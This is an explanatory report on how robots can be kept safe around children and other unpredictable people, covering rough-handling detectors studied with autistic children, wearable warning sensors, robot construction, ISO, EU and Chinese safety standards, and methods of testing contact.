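| Action | Recognised correctly, adults (%) | Recognised correctly, children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 90 | 98 |
| Shake | 86 | 91 |
| Hit | 84 | 67 |
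| Throw | 94 | 67 |
| Pick up | 84 | 52 |

The network's overall accuracy for children was 80 per cent, but half of the test examples were shakes, which it recognised well. Weighting every action equally would lower the figure to 75 per cent. The network often misclassified a child's gentle way of picking up a toy as shaking, probably because it was trained only on data from adults.

Alhaddad and colleagues assumed that autistic and neurotypical children hit and shake toys in similar ways. That may be true of hard blows, but it is less likely to be true when a child rocks with a toy in their arms or flaps while holding it, which the network could easily class as shaking.

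A later version, in *Real-Time Social Robot's Responses to Undesired Interactions Between Children and their Surroundings* (Alhaddad, Cabibihan and Bonarini, 2022), reached 90 per cent on recordings of six adults. The researchers also tried it with ten children, who shook, hit and threw the toys for three minutes each. It recognised shaking and throwing fairly well but often confused hits with the other two actions. Some children held the toy in one hand while hitting it, and many hit so gently that the toy only shook. The researchers say they did not test the system with children with different degrees of autism.

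The program in the 2022 study took 0.004 seconds to produce a result, but it first had to collect a full second of data, made up of 30 readings taken at about 30 a second. A robot thrown from a metre away at 7.5 metres per second arrives after 0.13 seconds. In the 2019 study, the pattern that marks a throw also includes the spike on landing. This kind of recognition can be used to alert a therapist that a throw has happened, but it comes too late to protect the person in the way. Even a perfect detector would not help much, because a robot cannot stop itself in mid-air.

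Recognising shaking or repeated hitting is more useful, because these can go on for several seconds and may come before a throw. Alhaddad and colleagues suggest that either could be an early sign of a meltdown, but they had no recordings of real meltdowns to test this with.

### Should the robot protest?

If a robot detects rough handling, it could make a sound to show the child that it doesn't like being treated that way. *Influence of Reaction Time in the Emotional Response of a Companion Robot* (Alhaddad, Cabibihan and Bonarini, 2020) tested how soon the sound has to follow. Thirty neurotypical pupils aged 8 to 13 picked up, shook and threw toys that responded with sounds of surprise, annoyance or pain after 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, with ten children for each delay. Afterwards the children rated five statements, such as "The robot liked it when I shook it".

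With the two shorter delays, more than 70 per cent of the children disagreed with that statement, as the researchers intended. With the 1.5-second delay, 70 per cent agreed. The researchers suspect that the slow toy was sometimes still reacting to the child picking it up after the shaking had begun. They recommend a response within a second.

The evidence for that limit is thin. The groups differed significantly only on the statement about shaking (p = 0.023), and the usual correction for testing five statements requires a p-value below 0.01. The result is plausible, since a late reaction is harder to connect with its cause, but it needs a larger study.

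It is also unclear whether protest sounds would work for an autistic child. Some might not recognise a recorded groan as pain, and some might find it funny and shake the robot again to hear it. An extra sound could further distress a child who is already overwhelmed by noise. Alhaddad and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to children with special needs, and that even neurotypical children misread some of the sounds, which adults had chosen. A robot that goes quiet and still would probably be a safer default during a meltdown, and a therapist could switch on the sounds for a child who understands them.

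### Can sensors on the child give earlier warning?

An accelerometer in the robot measures nothing until the child touches the robot. Sensors on the child's body could give earlier warning, because stress often shows in the heart rate before it shows in behaviour. In *Heart rate increase predicts challenging behavior episodes in preschoolers with autism*, a rise in heart rate moderately predicted challenging behaviour, defined broadly as behaviour that may harm somebody or disrupt an activity. The rise was similar in children of different ages and language abilities. The study recommends replication in larger samples.

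*Detection of challenging behaviours of children with autism using wearable sensors* (Alban, Ayesh and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to sessions with social robots. In a 2023 follow-up, five autistic boys aged 7 to 10 at a centre in Doha wore a wristband that measured movement, heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. They played with ordinary toys, a humanoid robot and a furry robot seal while a teacher or caregiver helped. These data came from autistic children who were not acting, unlike the recordings used for the rough-handling detectors.

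The best program classified 99 per cent of the test data correctly. It found 99 per cent of the challenging behaviour, and 88 per cent of its alarms were right. These results probably overstate how well the program works. Challenging behaviour took up between 2 and 18 per cent of each session, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been right 82 to 98 per cent of the time. There were only 17 episodes, and the researchers split a single data set, using 30 per cent to test the program and the rest to train it. Neighbouring readings are nearly identical at 64 readings a second, so if readings from one episode ended up in both parts, the program could have recognised the episode instead of the behaviour.

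Movement alone gave poor results, and adding heart rate improved them greatly. Heart rate may be a good sign of distress. But heart rate and skin temperature change slowly, so the program could also have used them to identify which part of the session a reading came from. Testing it on a new child, or on the same child on another day, would help distinguish these explanations.

The definition of challenging behaviour is also a problem, because it included arm flapping and other repetitive movements as well as head banging, kicking and scratching. Hand-flapping can be a sign of excitement and usually hurts nobody. A robot that treated it as a warning would keep backing away from a happy child, and adults might start trying to stop a harmless habit.

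*Feasibility of accelerometer technology with individuals with autism spectrum disorder* (2023) describes the evidence on using these sensors to detect aggression and self-injury as preliminary, and says researchers still need to establish whether the method is practical in real clinical assessments. In one earlier attempt, clinic staff acted out the behaviour to train a program, which then correctly recognised 70 per cent of the behaviour in a session with one autistic child.

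Models trained on data from wearable sensors in special-education classrooms have predicted challenging behaviour up to ten minutes ahead with a score of 0.78. This means that, given one moment that precedes an episode and one that doesn't, such a model ranks the first as riskier 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a typical setting, it would catch about 70 per cent of episodes and give a false alarm in 30 per cent of quiet periods. If 5 per cent of periods come before an episode, only about one alarm in nine would be followed by an episode.

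A forecast like that is far too vague for steering a robot arm. It may be good enough for a teacher, who could offer a break or put the robot away, neither of which does much harm after a false alarm. But a child may not tolerate the sensor. The wristband's users warned that children might pull it off, throw it or hurt themselves with it while banging their heads. Other researchers have put the heart monitor in the pocket of a vest, with the electrodes on the child's back, where they are harder to reach.

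### Sturdier, lighter or softer?

For throws, the robot's construction matters more than its software, because only the construction can help within a tenth of a second. The most urgent change is to stop it breaking into sharp pieces. Designers can also round its edges and avoid parts that stick out, like the small chimney on the dummy robot.

A lighter robot moves a person's head more slowly when it hits them. In the example above, halving the robot's mass to 0.275 kilograms would lower the head's speed after the impact from 1.1 to 0.6 metres per second. Children can throw a lighter object faster, which may offset some of that benefit. In tests with different kinds of dummy robots, both mass and shape significantly affected the head's acceleration.

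A soft cover helps less than one might expect. *Safety experiments for small robots investigating the potential of soft materials* (Alhaddad, Cabibihan and colleagues) varied the thickness and stiffness of three soft materials to see which would best reduce the head's acceleration. Neither thickness nor stiffness made a statistically significant difference.

One reason thin layers achieve little may be that they can crush only a short distance. When the dummy robot hits the head at 5 metres per second, the collision has to absorb up to 5.8 joules. Foam that crushes by 1 centimetre with a constant force would push on the head with 580 newtons, not much less than the 700 estimated for the bare robot. Foam that crushes by 3 centimetres would push with only about 195 newtons, but that is a thick layer for a robot 18 centimetres long. A thin cover is still worth having because it can prevent cuts.

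A large robot reverses some of these priorities. A child can't throw it, but they can hurt their foot kicking it or push it over onto somebody, so it needs a low centre of gravity and a wide base. Extra mass near the floor may make it safer.

### Adjusting the robot, the room and the supervision

Better construction limits the injury from a throw but doesn't reduce the distress that led to it. Changing the setting may help reduce that distress. Young people were found to be aggressive more often at day care than at home, which is consistent with the idea that crowds and demands contribute but doesn't prove it. A therapist can introduce the robot in a quiet room, with few other children nearby, and let the child decide when to approach. None of the studies described here compared rough handling of a robot in calm and busy rooms, which would be an easy experiment to run.

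The robot itself can also affect how children react. In the Doha sessions, some of the humanoid's sudden movements led to negative reactions. Most of the boys did not like the robot seal and preferred a colourful toy train that blew bubbles. These reactions are another reason to start with a slow, distant robot, and one with quiet motors if the child is sensitive to noise.

Calibrating a robot to each child makes sense because autistic children differ so much from one another. Burns, Seifi and colleagues (2021) are developing fabric sensors that let a robot distinguish different kinds of touch, and plan to let a therapist or caretaker customise its responses. For example, a robot could be set to answer one child's tight squeeze with a friendly sound, and never to initiate touch with another child. Warning signs may also need to be calibrated for each child, since the relative value of different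 body signals varied among the five boys in Doha. Even a statistical guarantee that held on average over autistic children would give little assurance about any one child.

A therapist who sees a child for an hour a week may have too few examples to calibrate the robot well. Parents and teachers know a lot about what each child likes and dislikes, so asking them is probably the quickest way to start. Asking the child, by whatever means the child communicates, also matters. The touch guidelines rely on the views of specialists, who may not know what a particular kind of touch feels like to an autistic person.

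A supervising adult can use this knowledge without new technology, by noticing when a child has had enough, moving other children out of throwing range and taking the robot away. But the adult can't catch a robot in flight, and has less attention for the child if they are also operating the robot. Supervision therefore works best with a robot that is safe to throw, so that a moment's inattention doesn't lead to a serious injury.

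None of the experiments in this section involved a robot arm that plans its path around an autistic child, so they provide little evidence on whether the planners and controllers in earlier sections would work well with autistic children. In principle, a worst-case shield would protect a child who flaps or lunges as well as any other child, if its top speed and contact limits suited children.

Hand-flapping could make the robot stop repeatedly, which might frustrate a child more than an adult. Frustration was the most common circumstance for aggression in Bronsard and colleagues' study. For a child who flaps, a robot that puts a toy on the table and withdraws before the child reaches for it may be safer and less annoying than one that attempts a handover.

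## How are robots tested and approved for people who behave unpredictably?

Most robots go on sale without any public authority having tested them. The manufacturer assesses the risks, decides which human behaviour to plan for and declares that the robot is safe enough. Laws and standards restrict these decisions, but they give much clearer guidance for a robot arm in a factory than for a humanoid in a shopping centre.

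### Which behaviour must a maker plan for?

Engineers begin a risk assessment by defining the robot's intended use, including what it will do, where, and who will be nearby. They then list everything that could hurt somebody, estimate each risk, reduce those that are too high and repeat the process. Under ISO 12100, the general machine safety standard on which the robot standards build, engineers should first change the design, then add guards or sensors, and use warnings only for the risks that remain. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard for robots outside factories, follows this order for most hazards. The order matters around young children, who may not be able to read a warning sign.

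Makers also have to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is unintended use that could result from readily predictable human behaviour. The examples in ISO 12100 include carelessness, reflex reactions to a malfunction, and the behaviour of children and disabled people. A worker jerking an arm when a robot malfunctions is therefore foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted when it would happen.

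The company that decides which behaviour is foreseeable usually has a commercial interest in that decision, since planning for more kinds of behaviour tends to make a robot slower and more expensive. Part 1 of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, applies to the robot itself and covers misuse "reasonably foreseeable by the manufacturer", according to Nimonik, a service that tracks standards. Part 2 applies to complete installations and leaves the same judgement to the integrator, the company that sets the robot up for a particular job (ISO, 2025). A regulator or court may disagree with either company, but often only after somebody has been hurt.

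The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty to anticipate misuse. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching precautions to how severe and uncertain the risk is. On that principle, the maker of a heavy robot could not ignore the risk of people lunging just because they rarely do.

### A child runs up to the robot

Suppose a delivery robot works in a shopping centre where 200 children pass it every day, and one child in 500 runs up to it. (These numbers are invented.) This will happen every two or three days, or about 146 times a year. The robot's maker could hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable, even though it may be unusual for any one child. In a fenced factory, the maker could reasonably assume that no child will be there, except on open days.

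Assumptions about who will be near the robot also affect how reliable its safety functions have to be. Many engineers set the required reliability with a chart from ISO 13849-1, based on how serious an injury would be, how often people are in danger and whether they could avoid it. If the possible injury is serious and people are rarely in danger, the chart gives performance level c when they can avoid the hazard and the stricter level d when they hardly can. Level c may therefore be enough for an adult who would step back, while a small child who would stand and watch requires level d. The draft standard for service robots uses similar factors. A higher level makes the stopping function less likely to fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption about how fast people move.

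"Misuse" is also an odd word for much of this behaviour. The girl in Xiangyang, for example, was not using the robot. EU machinery law covers people who are not using the machine by protecting every "exposed person", meaning anyone in the danger zone.

### Which standard covers which robot?

| Rules | Robots covered | Children nearby | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Not covered | Published in 2025 |
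| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including wearable ones | Not excluded | 2014 edition current, revision at final-draft stage |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry, including humanoids | Not covered | Committee draft |
| Toy-safety rules | Products for children's play | Covered | In force, with a new EU regulation applying from August 2030 |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes most of ISO/TS 15066, including its contact limits. In Part 2, the formula for separation distance is in a normative annex, which anyone claiming to follow the standard must apply, while the contact limits are in an informative annex, which only offers guidance.

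Both parts exclude children, in slightly different words. Part 2 does not cover hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". Part 1 excludes hazards that arise "when the public, all ages or non-working adults have access", and gives service robots and consumer products as examples, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). The introduction to Part 1, in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), describes a workplace that keeps the public out and where the operators are working adults.

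A company that installs an industrial arm in a café or classroom therefore can't use ISO 10218 as proof that the arm is safe there. Part 2 also excludes healthcare and aids for physically impaired people, which probably rules out most of the feeding and dressing robots described earlier. Even in a factory, buying a "collaborative robot" is little proof that it will be safe in use, and ISO avoids that term because only a complete application, including the tool, can be collaborative.

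ISO 13482 is the standard that most closely fits robots in homes or shopping centres. The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots and has clauses on collisions, physical contact and robots that lose their balance when they hit something. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour. ISO lists the revision as a final draft awaiting approval.

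According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, objects that this revision sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. The lack of limits matters most for children, because makers get no figure for how hard a home robot may press on a child. The complaint about tests goes a little far, since the 2024 draft has a clause on verification for most hazards and an example test of braking distance. Enforcement is normally a job for governments, not for a standards body.

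Toy rules, by contrast, start from how children behave. EU law requires toys to be safe when children use them in any foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". US federal tests simulate abuse. For toys meant for children aged three to eight, testers drop the toy four times from 3 feet and look for sharp points and edges. A toy dropped from that height lands at about 4.2 metres per second. In the meltdown tests in the previous section, the experimenter threw a dummy robot at up to 8 metres per second, which would give an object of the same mass about 3.6 times as much energy. The drop test also examines only the toy, not the injury it might cause if it hit someone's head. Toy rules also don't apply to a humanoid sold for research or performances just because children watch it.

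ISO 25785-1 is being written for robots that fall over without power, such as humanoids and robot dogs. According to ISO's proposal for the standard, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. Novanta, a company in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028.

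Even then, the standard won't cover public shows. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is limited to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls. If the operator in Xiangyang was steering the robot that way, both exclusions would have applied.

### What does the law require?

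The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that changes to the AI Act's timetable do not postpone the regulation. The version adopted in 2023 requires makers to assess foreseeable misuse. Where people and machines share a space, the design must prevent dangerous contact and account for psychological stress, which could well include fear of a fast-moving robot.

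Under this law, most makers may still assess their own machines, but they need an independent body to do it if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this term covers a neural network that detects people but stops learning before the robot is sold. If it doesn't, a maker could rely on such a network to stop the robot without any outside check.

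Makers who follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. According to Le Fil Robotique, no harmonised standard fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid, and none of the five relevant ISO texts listed in a guide for industrial buyers had been published when the guide was written. A humanoid's maker must therefore argue directly that it meets the law's general requirements. Buyers also need to define the robot's job first, because the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a hotel lobby.

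The rules on AI in machinery have become less certain. In May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies directly to high-risk systems, and gave the European Commission until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade-union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the delay. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show why. The machinery law does require some learning systems to store data on their safety decisions for a year, but only for the authorities, so the driver might never see it. The change does spare manufacturers from having to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules for the same brake.

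The United States relies mostly on voluntary standards and general law. It has adopted ISO 10218-1 as a national standard, according to The Robot Report. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. Most consumer products need no approval before sale, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if one proves dangerous. The exception is products designed mainly for children aged 12 or under, which generally have to be tested by an accepted laboratory. A household robot designed for adults would not need this testing, even if a toddler lives in the home.

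Peggy Johnson, who runs the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards to binding rules, Le Fil Robotique reports. Voluntary standards are easier to revise as robots change. But a firm under pressure to sell can ignore them, and makers have a large say in writing them.

China is moving faster on humanoids and has approved six national standards for them, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives one of them a GB/T number, which marks a recommended standard. The set includes a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) calls this limit a safety red line, although it is only a recommendation.

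Contact at that speed can still cause harm. If a 35-kilogram humanoid walks into a person's chest at 0.5 metres per second and behaves like a single rigid mass, the spring model predicts a peak force of about 340 newtons, above ISO's limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact. The robot is more likely to hit a small child in the face, where the model predicts about 270 newtons, four times the limit for the face. A real robot's joints give way, so the actual forces may be lower.

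On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing nine mandatory standards for humanoids, with comments open until 9 December (MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026)). The standards have yet to be written, so there are no force limits to examine. One will cover mechanical safety. Another, on ethics, is aimed at robots in home care, childcare and similar settings and would require users to agree before any intimate physical contact, according to Stan (2026), in *Humanoid robot ethics standard*. Stan adds that Unitree, the maker of the G1, is helping to draft the ethics standard. Its engineers know the robots' weaknesses well, but the company will also have to comply with the standard.

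The Chinese government wants industry to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, but its draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards runs until 2028 (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). Many of the robots will therefore be at work before the standards exist.

### How do engineers measure contact?

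ISO/PAS 5672, a specification from 2023, describes how to check a robot against the contact limits. Engineers use the risk assessment to choose test points where the robot might hit or squeeze somebody. They fix a measuring device at each point. The device contains a force sensor, a spring as stiff as the relevant part of the body, and a soft cover that imitates skin and flesh. A thin film records the pressure. The robot then drives into the device at its working speed. The engineers compare the force in the first half-second with the limit for transient contact, and any force after that with the limit for sustained pressing.

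A fixed measuring device acts like a trapped body part, so it overestimates the force on a body part that is free to recoil. For an arm with a reflected mass of 4 kilograms, the spring model predicts 2.8 times as much force on a fixed device as on a free hand. Engineers can correct for the difference or accept the higher reading as a safety margin.

When a person lunges at the robot, the test instead underestimates the force. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second, the device measures a collision at that speed. If a person lunges towards it at 2 metres per second, they collide at 2.25 metres per second, and the spring model predicts nine times the measured force. The measurements also cover only the contact points the testers anticipated, and a person who stumbles or dodges may hit the robot somewhere else.

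Engineers lack both the right spring for tests that represent children and a limit to compare the results with. The specification is written for workplaces and professional services, but engineers may apply its methods to consumer robots if they think it appropriate.

### How can anyone test the unexpected?

Crash-test dummies let engineers study blows that would be unethical to try on people, and car-safety laboratories have dummies of children as well as adults. But engineers can learn little about pain or bruises from these dummies, which don't grab, dodge or fall over in surprise. A second machine can throw a dummy's arm at the robot, as in the experiment with the wooden hand, but it makes only the movements that engineers program.

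In a scripted intrusion, a tester deliberately breaks an assumption in the robot's design, for example by running towards the robot or reaching over a sensor. This tests the whole system, including real cameras and brakes. However, there are often too few trials to detect rare failures. If a robot stops correctly 30 times in a row, its failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent. The testers also know what they are about to do and are rarely young children, so they may not move as unpredictably as the people the robot will meet.

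Simulation allows many more attempts, and a program can search for the most dangerous movement instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. It looks for

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in H}\ \rho(h)$$

where $H$ is the set of human movements the engineers allow and $\rho(h)$ is the smallest safety margin during movement $h$, such as the contact limit minus the predicted contact energy. A negative margin means that the robot has failed. The program tries some movements, keeps those with the smallest margins, varies them and tries again.

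Suppose an arm repeats a 10-second task and is dangerous only if someone reaches in from one of eight directions during one particular tenth of a second. A random intrusion has a 1 in 800 chance of finding the fault, so 30 random intrusions have less than a 4 per cent chance. A simulator can easily run thousands of attempts and use near misses to direct the search towards the fault.

If the search finds nothing, the robot may still be dangerous, because the program may have missed the worst movement or the engineers may have left it out of $H$. For example, a set based on adults who walk upright does not include a toddler crawling under the table. If simulated cameras work better than real ones, the search will also miss failures that begin with bad sensing. A safety shield avoids only the problem of missing the worst movement in $H$, because it checks a bound on all the movements in the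 set instead of sampling them.

One of the six Chinese standards sets out a common simulation platform where, according to Beijing Daily, every company faces the same scenarios. This makes results comparable, but a company could also tune its robot to pass the known scenarios. The performance figures in the other standards don't measure safety. A robot that grasps 90 per cent of rigid objects might still injure someone by dropping one of the rest. ISO 18646-5 (2026) describes tests of how well legged robots walk, and its scope explicitly excludes using them to verify safety.

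Trials with human participants can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to script or simulate. They work best when researchers deliberately recruit a varied group, since a small random sample will probably include nobody who moves in a rare way. Even then, people tend to be careful in a laboratory, especially when a researcher has just read them a list of risks.

### Testing with children

Startling children with a robot and recording their reactions would be the most informative test, but also the hardest to justify. In the US, federal rules generally limit research that offers a child no direct benefit to minimal risk, or slightly more under strict conditions. Parents have to give permission, and children who are old enough have to agree as well. A child cannot properly agree to a surprise, because explaining it beforehand would change the reaction. A bad fright might also leave a child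 afraid of a robot meant to help them, which is a particular concern for autistic children in therapy.

Researchers can learn a lot without frightening children. They could film children playing tag, catching balls and grabbing toys from each other, and measure how fast they move and how far they reach. They could then replay these movements in simulation, or have a machine repeat them with a child-sized dummy beside a real robot. Children could also play near a slow, soft robot too weak to hurt them, and could stop whenever they like. These methods would provide speed limits and test cases, but they would not show how a child reacts when a large robot suddenly swings towards them, or how much force a child can tolerate.

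### Should robots wait until there are limits for children?

The first argument for keeping robots out of public places until governments set limits is consent. A factory worker accepts some risk, receives training and can refuse the job, whereas a child in a shopping centre has not agreed to any risk. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a talk for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook both balance and untrained users, and both matter in public places. If governments set limits only after allowing robots in, they will base them partly on injuries to children.

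Force limits for children may never be set, because the experiments needed to establish them are mostly unethical. Families already live with doors, dogs and bicycles, none of which has to meet such a limit. Waiting for limits would also delay help for people who need it. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine care homes in 2036 where humanoids fetch laundry and coffee so that exhausted staff have time for the residents, though they stress that this will remain fiction without robot safety. A disabled parent who could eat independently with a robot's help has a strong claim not to wait for a study of toddlers. However, a robot can approach a child, unlike a door, and parents have not had generations to learn how it can cause injury.

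For many robots, the lack of limits for children makes little difference to the decision. A moving part with an effective mass of 1 kilogram and a speed of 0.2 metres per second carries 0.02 joules, less than a fifth of what SARA shield allows against an adult's face. There is little reason to keep a robot with such a part out of a nursery if its motors are too weak to pinch hard and it has no sharp edges. A falling humanoid carries 200 joules, which no plausible limit for children would permit, so it needs a barrier or a clear space around it.

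The limits matter most for robots in between, such as a kitchen arm strong enough to lift a full kettle. Until somebody establishes them, such an arm should stop whenever a child could reach it. This applies even if the maker sells it only to households without young children, because the maker can readily foresee that grandchildren will visit.
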